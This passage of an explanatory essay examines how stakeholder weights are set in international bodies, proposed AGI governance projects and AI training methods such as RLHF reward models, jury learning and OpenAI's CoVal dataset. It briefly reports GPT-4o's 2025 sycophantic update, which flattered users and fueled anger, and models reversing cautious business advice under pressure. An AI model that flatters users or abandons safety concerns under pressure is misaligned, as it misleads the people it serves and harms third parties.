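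One vote per state can also follow from a concern for individuals. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes a result by Beisbart and Bovens for the case where everyone within a country agrees. Maximizing total welfare then requires weights proportional to population, but giving every person the same expected welfare requires equal weights for countries, since each citizen wins exactly when her country does. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) instead seeks to make the assembly's decisions match a referendum of the whole population as closely as possible.

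The formula also accounts for unrepresentative governments. If a dictator's vote is unrelated to what the population wants, it contains no information about the population's welfare. Barberà and Jackson conclude that a large country with such a dictator should have less weight than a small country with a responsive representative. Few dictators would accept this, but it would be a good principle if someone could measure responsiveness without bias.

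Applying the formula to AI would be difficult. It assumes that opinions in different countries are independent, but a widely reported accident could turn people against a model everywhere at once. Barberà and Jackson note that when opinions are correlated across borders, the best rule is generally more complicated than a weighted vote. The formula also needs a common scale of welfare, as Harsanyi's weighted sum does. Barberà and Jackson avoid needing one in their model of blocs by treating everyone as caring equally, but this leaves out the differences in stakes that might justify giving some countries more weight.

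### Weights in existing institutions

No major international body uses the square-root rule. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and important questions need two-thirds of the votes cast. The least populous two-thirds of members have less than a tenth of the world's people, but they could in principle pass a resolution over every other member's objections. Large countries tolerate this partly because most of the Assembly's resolutions don't bind them. *Voting Structures and the Square Root Law* (2009) contrasts the Assembly with the British Labour Party's old conference rules, which gave each trade union votes in proportion to its membership.

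The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws that bind members, counts countries both equally and by population. Most decisions need the support of 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27), and those states must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy can't stop a law by themselves, even though they have nearly half the population. This double majority avoids choosing a single ratio between the weights of large and small countries.

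Sweden proposed Council weights similar to the square-root rule before a treaty conference in 2000, and Poland argued for the rule itself in 2007. Machover reports that Sweden got little support and that Poland was almost alone. Countries of about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, would have gained the most. Barberà and Jackson found that the weights the EU adopted in 2000 closely fit their model with blocs of equal size, while the population weights proposed in 2003 fit their model in which every country has the same number of blocs. They thought the truth probably lay between the two.

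The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights its members mainly by their economies. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which sets how much it contributes and can borrow. Petróczy explains that a member gets the same number of basic votes as every other member, plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights of its quota. (A special drawing right is a reserve asset whose value depends on five major currencies.)

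Under the formula that the IMF adopted in 2008, a country's calculated share of the quotas is

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>

rescaled so that all the shares sum to 1. Each term is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60 percent output at market exchange rates and 40 percent output adjusted for local prices. Openness measures a country's foreign payments and receipts, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the largest shares: a country a thousand times larger than another on every measure gets about 708 times its share.

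This is the most explicit formula for national weights in any large institution, but governments still negotiate the actual quotas, which differ substantially from the calculated ones. Petróczy cites research by Clark linking voting weights in the IMF and World Bank to military alliances and social networks as well as economic figures.

Most IMF decisions need 50 percent of the votes, and some important ones need 85 percent. The United States has about 16.5 percent, enough to block any decision that needs 85 percent. Petróczy calculates that members' power to affect decisions would match their share of the votes most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent. Changing the threshold might be easier than renegotiating the quotas of 191 members, but it would only bring power closer to the existing weights, whether or not those weights are justified.

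### Votes for investors and heavy users

Some proposals would give nations a direct vote over the most capable AI systems. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research organization Forethought (2025), bases its proposal on Intelsat, the body that built the first global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

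When Intelsat began in 1964, its members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Counting long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised its share, so members who agreed to base votes on usage could still disagree about which usage to count.

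Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent, so some European countries had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 percent beyond the US votes, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

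The United States got this favorable start by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the system. This is a useful precedent for AI because temporary weights could let countries cooperate before they agree on permanent ones. But the Americans expected their lead in satellites to shrink, and a country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to offer the same terms.

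Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into specific numbers. Members would own shares in a joint project and agree not to train the most advanced models outside it. The shares would be:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, which accept the project's limits on training | 10% |
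| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The other founders would be the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These would include releasing a model and setting limits on its equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec, such as one preventing the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the threshold. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project left those nonvoting shares out of the total, the United States would have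 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and the founders' separate vote would be the only check on it.

The proposal would divide half of the 10 percent for countries in good standing equally among them and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, a country of a billion people would get about 0.65 percent of the project and a country of a million about 0.027 percent. The ratio, roughly 25 to 1, is close to what the square-root rule gives, though the proposal reaches it by averaging an equal split and a split by population. These shares might bring money without much say. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, but only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board.

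The proposal doesn't present its weights as fair. It calls the small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international limits on AGI. The United States' 52 percent of the vote reflects what it could do without a deal, as in bargaining theory, rather than what it is owed. The other founders' votes might mean little once the United States had the system on its own soil, so the proposal would put half of the data centers in other founding countries, give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut the centers down, and split the encrypted model among the founders. If those safeguards worked, they could protect the smaller founders better than a few extra percentage points of the vote.

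The UN's new bodies for AI give nations more equal influence but have much less power, and neither can order an AI company to change a model. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General recommends the experts, and the Assembly, where each state has one vote, appoints them. They serve as individuals rather than as government delegates, and no more than two may have the same nationality, so India has the same limit as Malta. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and other groups, and its co-chairs summarize the discussion rather than put binding rules to a vote.

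### What nations can already require by law

Nations can influence AI behavior without votes in an international body, because each can pass laws for its own territory. A legal requirement works more like a place in a priority order than like a weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) generally forbids the company from adapting its own consumer products to a particular country in ways that override anything above the spec's weakest defaults, except to comply with the law. An Estonian law could therefore change a rule that Estonian users can't, but the government's preference alone could change little.

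OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that localization can change a model's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. When a law requires ChatGPT to omit information, the response should state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The response should also identify anything added. In Estonia, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

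Letting an AI's defaults vary by country reduces the need for weights. If Estonian and Japanese students can have different defaults, neither country has to outvote the other, just as people dividing a cake don't have to agree on which piece is best. Nations need a shared decision mainly for things that can't vary by country, such as whether to train a more dangerous model or release one that anyone can copy.

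Every state has the same formal authority over what companies do within its borders. But in practice national law gives more influence to large economies and the home countries of AI companies, though no treaty sets their weights. A company can leave a country of a million people at little cost, but it can't easily give up one of its largest markets. The country where it keeps its staff and computers can also restrict what it offers everywhere else.

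The problem of unrepresentative governments also arises with law. Suppose a government makes it illegal for chatbots to describe a protest. Telling users that something is missing would be better than omitting it silently, but they still wouldn't learn what happened. OpenAI's published limits forbid using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, including in its work with governments. If a law conflicts with those limits, OpenAI has to decide whether to comply, refuse or leave the country. Its staff would then be judging whether a government's demand deserves respect, even though giving nations authority was supposed to keep companies from making that judgment.

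## The weights that AI training already applies

An AI company that trains a model on people's ratings gives some people's preferences more weight than others', even if nobody at the company discusses weights. Each person's weight depends on who rated the model's answers, how many they rated, and which answers they saw.

### How a share of the data becomes a weight

A common way to shape a model's behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Finally, the company trains the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

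The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split, and if one leads by 1, it predicts that raters will choose that answer 73 percent of the time. The formula has no term for the rater, so each answer has a single score for everybody.

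Suppose the company collects 100 comparisons between answers A and B. Group X supplies 90 of them and prefers A 70 percent of the time, so it chooses A 63 times and B 27 times. Group Y supplies the other 10 and always prefers B. In the pooled data A wins 63 to 37, so the reward model gives A the higher score. If the two groups had equal weight, support for A would be the average of 70 percent and zero, and B would win 65 to 35. B would win in the pooled data only if group Y supplied more than two-sevenths of the comparisons.

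Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF* (a different Chakraborty from the one who studies fair division), write the pooled preference as a weighted sum:

p(A over B) = η<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub>(A over B) + … + η<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>(A over B)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which group i prefers A, and η<sub>i</sub>, the group's weight, is its share of the comparisons. A rater who makes 200 comparisons has 200 times the weight of one who makes a single comparison, and a non-user who never rates anything has a weight of zero.

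To measure the effect, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the part of raters from two groups with different preferences. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and tested how often each model predicted a group's choices correctly:

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
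| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

For a minority that made up a third of the raters, the reward model was already slightly less accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. Real groups may agree more often than these simulated ones, and would then lose less. But a company could easily miss the problem. If it tested the 10-to-1 reward model on raters mixed in the same ratio, overall accuracy would be about 69 percent, the same as for the balanced model.

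### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's income. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

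Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins as closely as possible. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers that win most often end up with the highest scores.

The Borda winner can lose to another answer head to head. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, for an average of 60 percent. B gets only 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent, so B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A. Without C on the list, A would have won. As with normalized welfare, whoever writes the list of options can shift influence.

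Raters can also gain by lying. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooling also discards information about how much each answer matters to each person. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose reading about the grants lowers welfare by 1 unit for each of 80 percent of users and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grants would raise average welfare by 3.2 units, but it loses the comparison 80 to 20.

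Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the rater cares. In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's welfare from an answer with that answer's percentile in her own ranking. An answer that determines whether a student can afford college counts no more than any other rater's favorite. When raters differ only through random errors that affect every answer alike, the pooled ranking generally matches average welfare.

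Their method trains the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of ratings preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the figure fell to 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. This scoring gives more weight to raters who object to an answer, which is useful when they have noticed a danger, but it would give the same extra weight to a few raters who objected out of prejudice.

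### Choosing the weights openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the weights an explicit setting in software that decides whether an online comment is toxic, a question on which raters often disagree. The system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The person running it specifies a jury, for example twelve seats divided equally between men and women and among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

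If groups X and Y above each held six seats on a jury, the jury would favor B by 65 to 35 on average. A would win on average only if X held at least nine of the twelve seats.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the raters in a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the system's decisions, so the choice of weights matters in practice, although most comments got the same verdict.

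The method needs enough raters from every group that gets a seat and accurate predictions of what they would say. It also depends on the moderator who allots the seats. The jurors never vote on the new comment and may not know they are on the jury. A group with half the seats therefore gets a good deal of consideration, but the moderator holds the decision-making power.

Chakraborty and colleagues replace the weights with a rule that favors whichever group is worst off. Their method, max-min training, looks for the model that makes the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

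maximize over models π: min over groups i of [average r<sub>i</sub> under π], minus a penalty for drift

The method first sorts raters into groups by their choices. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training, it adjusts the language model in favor of the group with the lowest reward. In one test with simulated raters, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time by one group's preferences and 60 percent by the other's. For a model trained on pooled data with a 10-to-1 majority, the figures were 55 and 45 percent.

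In these results the minority does better and the majority does no worse, but the method has to compare one group's reward with another's, and Bradley-Terry scores don't support that comparison. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group looks worst off.

Suppose group X still prefers A 70 percent of the time, and group Y now prefers B 99 percent of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is then about 0.85 for X and 4.6 for Y. If each group's less preferred answer scores zero, max-min training, ignoring the penalty for drift, produces A 84 percent of the time, because an occasional B is enough to raise Y's average score to X's. If each group's favorite scores zero instead, max-min training produces A only 16 percent of the time, even though the raters' choices are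 the same.

Measuring each group's gain relative to the model's behavior before training would remove the arbitrary zero, as bargaining theorists measure gains from the disagreement point. The company would still have to decide how many groups to look for, a number Chakraborty and colleagues fix in advance. Each group also gets the same protection whatever its size, so splitting or merging groups can change the result.

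### When OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight

Companies also weight different kinds of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers during training on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main training signal, which had limited this behavior, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

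A small change in weights can be enough to reverse a choice. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings have 40 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.62 to 0.60. At 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI faced a similar conflict when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later called the decision wrong.

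The episode suggests that giving people more say over a model is different from giving their interests more consideration. Users' reactions had more influence over the model, and OpenAI judged the resulting model to be worse for them. But a thumbs-up is a narrow kind of say, since it records how someone felt about one answer just after reading it. The same users might have voted against flattery if OpenAI had asked them how a model should behave.

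OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a better measure of what users want, but it still leaves out other people. If a model encourages a man's anger at his sister, she has no way to rate the response.

### Asking a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more deliberate attempt to find out what people want. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and rated what a good answer should do or avoid.

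About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people. If every participant counted equally, Americans had about eight times the weight they would have in a count of all humanity. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants had a say only on the questions it asked.

To compare the results with its Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is encouraging but may be a little too high, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the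 rules.

Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. It rejected participants' wish for more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults pending more research.

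OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants considered each prompt on its own, so they had little occasion to think about the effect of a campaign sending a million personalized messages. Most of the people receiving those messages would also be outside the conversation. OpenAI gave its concern for these non-users more weight than the participants' views.

The survey gave participants some say, because their answers led to changes. But OpenAI's staff kept a veto, and the company said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority, so participants had the least influence over the rules that are most binding on everyone. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

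### The weights inside CoVal

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a record of why people preferred some answers to others. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 to 10 by how strongly they wanted an answer to avoid or meet them, and could add their own. Language models helped remove unclear or irrelevant material, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

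The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. When a model's answer meets a criterion, its score changes by

average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)<sup>1/4</sup>

Hitzig and colleagues then divide the total by the highest score that any answer could achieve. The fourth root gives a little extra weight to criteria that many people rated. Sixteen people who give a criterion an average rating of 8 contribute 8 × 2 = 16. If one person writes her own criterion and rates it 8, she contributes 8 × 1 = 8, because only she rated it. She therefore has half as much weight as the sixteen people together, and eight times as much as each of them.

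This could be a reasonable way to keep unusual concerns from disappearing. It also gives more weight to people who write extra criteria, which resembles the weighting by engagement that Baum called "vote early and often".

A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and gives them equal weight. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria in the full version include avoiding unrequested moral or religious commentary and explaining the relevant Islamic context. The core version omits both but includes mentioning the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

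They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, 297 of them new to the project. The scores were a weak guide to individual preferences, with raters preferring the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores were a fair guide to the crowd's combined ranking, putting about 75 percent of pairs in the right order.

CoVal's main advantage over an ordinary reward model is that outsiders can see and change its weights. Someone who thinks a criterion is inappropriate can remove it, recalculate, and check whether one model still scores higher than another. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that training a model to maximize them could produce long answers written to meet every criterion.

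### An earlier trial with a public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a comparable trial called Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution, a written list of principles, and trained an experimental model to follow it.

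The organizers weighted opinion groups instead of just counting individual votes. Software grouped participants by how they voted, and a rule's score was roughly the product of its support in each group. Suppose one group has 90 members and another has 10. A rule with 95 percent support in the large group and 10 percent in the small one has 86.5 percent support overall, but its product is only 0.095. A rule with 70 percent support in each group ranks higher because its product is 0.49. Like weighted Nash welfare, the product heavily penalizes any result that leaves one party with almost nothing.

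Participants in the American trial had more control over the agenda than those in OpenAI's survey, because they could write the rules themselves. Anthropic also trained a model directly on their rules, although its staff removed duplicates and edited the wording. But less depended on their choices, because that model was an experiment, whereas OpenAI's survey changed the rules for products that hundreds of millions of people used.

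### How a trained model ranks stakeholders

Outsiders can also look for weights in what a finished model recommends. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave language models eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, and asked them to rank five stakeholders: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Park gave a stakeholder 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on down to 1, then divided each score by 15 so that the weights summed to 1. Equal treatment would give each stakeholder an average weight of 0.200, and no stakeholder could get more than 0.333.

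Park compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One was the base model, which had learned to predict text. The other had gone through further training to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version produced 400 rankings:

| | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average weight | 0.279 | 0.199 |
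| Customers' average weight | 0.208 | 0.275 |
| Total distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The figure of 0.279 for shareholders therefore describes the model before the training meant to align it. That training lowered shareholders to almost exactly an equal share and raised customers to nearly the weight shareholders had held before. The combined weight of the other three stakeholders went from about 0.51 to 0.53. After training, the model favored customers instead of shareholders, and its weights were hardly more equal.

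This is clear evidence that training can move priorities a long way without making them neutral. Park ran the ranking task only on one small model and its base version, so the evidence about current products is limited. The "customers" were also customers of the imaginary firms, so the weights describe how the model would advise a business, not how Meta ranks its own users.

A business customer that dislikes such defaults may find them hard to change. In a separate experiment, Park gave models 20 choices, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still legal. He then added pressure toward the riskier or less scrupulous option, for example by saying that the firm was close to bankruptcy. In cases where a model had at first favored the more cautious or ethical option, this pressure reversed its recommendation 67 percent of the time for the base Llama model, 9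 percent for the trained Llama model, 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Park concludes that choosing a supplier partly means choosing its priorities, and this is well supported, given how much the two commercial models differed. His experiment doesn't fully support his other conclusion, that better prompting can't solve the problem, because it tried only three short descriptions of business pressure. A firm could give a model much more detailed instructions about whose interests should come first. Some of the rigidity is also desirable, because a model that dropped its concern for food safety whenever a firm mentioned bankruptcy would give very little weight to the people who eat the food.

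## Whether any procedure can set the weights

An AI company that didn't want to choose the weights itself could ask other people to choose them. Users, governments and non-users would each propose a weight for the company, and the company would combine the proposals. If person k proposes r<sub>k</sub>, the simplest method is an average:

w = a<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>

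The numbers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> add up to 1, and each sets how much one person's proposal counts. But these numbers are weights too, so the company has to choose some weights before it can ask anybody what the weights should be. It could hold an earlier round in which people proposed the values of a, but that round would also need a list of people and a set of numbers.

The same problem arises for any procedure that turns people's reports into weights. Whoever designs it must first decide who reports and how much each report counts. This regress argument applies to medians, votes and auctions as well as averages, because each takes reports from some people and not others and has a fixed way of responding to each report. Adding rounds doesn't help, because somebody eventually has to decide without a procedure, as Seth Baum argued about AI designers.

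That person may still have good reasons. The regress argument doesn't show that one starting point is as good as another, and how much it matters in practice depends on how much people disagree. If everybody proposes 0.5, the average is 0.5 whatever the values of a. A procedure might avoid the regress if people agreed closely enough, or if it could work out the values of a from the reports.

### Asking the parties

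In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put the question to the people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to shelters, food pantries and similar organizations. Its staff had been matching donations to recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but it can leave needier neighborhoods with less because donors are often in wealthier areas.

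Over a year, the researchers helped 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one) build small models of their own priorities. When a donation came in, each model would rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count would combine the rankings. The researchers also asked whether every group's opinion should count equally. All but one of the participants who answered thought that it should depend on the group's role, and the researchers averaged their proposed weights:

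| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the most weight, because the staff ran the operation and knew the most about all of it. Fourteen of 15, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last, because donors have no part in the process once the food leaves their doors. Participants gave recipient organizations some weight because a donation is no use if the recipient won't take it, and gave volunteers some because they deal with both ends of the delivery. Participants based these weights mostly on knowledge and involvement, whereas weighting by stake would probably have given the most weight to the people who eat the food.

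Lee and colleagues left out the recipient organizations' clients because clients generally don't know where their food comes from and so have no experience of how the service works. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead, so clients' interests were considered but clients had no say themselves. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version.

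The participants also didn't decide how much each of their proposals counted. Nearly all of them rejected equal weights for the four groups, yet the researchers gave each participant an equal say when averaging the proposals. That is a sensible default, but they could also have given each group an equal say. Of the 15 people who completed every session, five came from recipient organizations, five were volunteers, three were staff and two were donors. If these were the 15 who proposed weights, donors had 13 percent of the say over the weights. Averaging within each group first, and then across groups, would have given donors 25 percent.

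The choice between the two averages probably mattered little here, because 13 of the 15 people put the staff first and almost any way of counting the 15 proposals would have kept the staff on top. Changing who was on the list could have mattered more. If 15 clients had joined and each had proposed 20 percent for the staff, the staff's average would have fallen from 46 to 33 percent. When the people on a list largely agree, how much each of them counts may not matter, but their agreement doesn't show that the right people are on the list.

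In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the resulting algorithm cut the median delivery distance from 6.15 miles under the charity's dispatchers to 5.5 and sent more food to neighborhoods with high poverty. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on a scale where 0 means that every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all. Clients might have been better off even though they had no say. But the researchers compared the algorithm only with human dispatchers and random choice, not with the same algorithm under other weights, so the results don't show that 46 percent was the right weight for the staff.

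### Letting the parties rate one another

An AI company and its users could instead decide the weights together. Suppose the company thinks its weight should be 0.7 and the users think it should be 0.4. The average is 0.55, but taking a plain average gives both opinions equal weight, and the two parties were trying to decide how much weight each should get.

A cleverer method counts each party's opinion by the weight that the party ends up with. If the company's final weight is w, its opinion counts for w and the users' for 1 − w:

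w = 0.7w + 0.4(1 − w)

The solution is w = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The parties can also reach it in rounds. If they start as equals, the company gets 0.55 in the first round, 0.565 in the second and 0.57 in the third. If the company starts with 0.1, it gets 0.43, then 0.53, and approaches the same value. Of these methods, this one comes closest to escaping the regress, because the result depends only on the reports and not on the starting values of a.

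Unfortunately, the method rewards the party that thinks most highly of itself:

| Company's rating of itself | Plain average | Weighted by the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

A company that rates itself at 1 ends up with all the weight, because it gives none away while users give it 40 percent of theirs in every round. If users also rate themselves at 1, the equation becomes w = w, which any division satisfies, so the parties keep whatever weights they started with. Someone also still has to decide that only the company and its users will take part.

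### Removing self-rating

The obvious remedy is to stop people from rating themselves. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) look for rules with three properties. Each participant reports only what the others deserve relative to one another. Her report does not affect her own share. If some division agrees with everybody's reports, the rule selects it.

Suppose the participants are an AI company, its users and non-users. The company says that users deserve twice as much as non-users. Users say that the company deserves twice as much as non-users. Non-users say that the company and users deserve equal shares. A division of 40, 40 and 20 percent is consistent with all three claims, so the rule must produce it.

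If the reports conflict, the rule for three participants works out each share from the other two participants' reports. The company's share is

1 / (1 + U/C + N/C)

where U/C is the ratio of users' share to the company's, as reported by non-users, and N/C is the ratio of non-users' share to the company's, as reported by users. Suppose non-users now say that the company deserves only a quarter of what users do. The company's share falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 0.5), or 18.2 percent, and users' share rises to 57.1 percent. Non-users still get 20 percent, because their own report doesn't enter the formula for their share.

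These shares add up to 95.3 percent. The remaining 4.7 percent has to go to waste, because sharing it out in proportion would raise the non-users' share to 21 percent and reward them for changing their report. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no other rule for three participants has all three properties, and that this one wastes something whenever the reports conflict. The rule is unique because changing one participant's report is always enough to make the three reports agree. Since her share can't depend on her own report, it has to be what she would get in that agreed division.

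With four or more participants, none of the weight has to be wasted. For governments, the company, users and non-users, the rule would split the total weight into four equal parts. For the first part, it would ignore the company's reports and calculate shares for the other three from what they report about one another. The company would get whatever remains of that part. The rule would then do the same for the other three parts, with a different participant in the company's place each time. No participant's report would affect its own share.

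This removes the most blatant way of cheating, and a firm's partners could use the rule to divide a bonus. The rule doesn't depend on any view of why people deserve a share. Reports can reflect effort, need or prior rights, so the company may rate others by what they contributed while non-users rate them by what they could lose. The rule combines these ratings without establishing which basis is right.

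Someone still has to decide who the participants are. The rules treat all raters alike, which fixes the values of a in advance. The designer also has to choose among infinitely many rules that have the three properties. For example, a rule can combine the two reports on each pair by taking their geometric mean or the larger one, and these methods give different shares when people disagree. With four participants, each also has to know enough to compare the other three.

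De Clippel and colleagues show that a participant has nothing to gain by lying, but they also assume that she cares only about her own share. That assumption suits money better than weights, because someone who will share a decision with the others also cares how much weight each of them has. Non-users might rate governments above the company simply because governments are more likely to vote with them. The non-users' own voting power can also depend on how the others divide the remaining votes. Two participants could also agree to rate each other highly, which the ban on self-rating does not prevent.

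### Claims that add up to more than the whole

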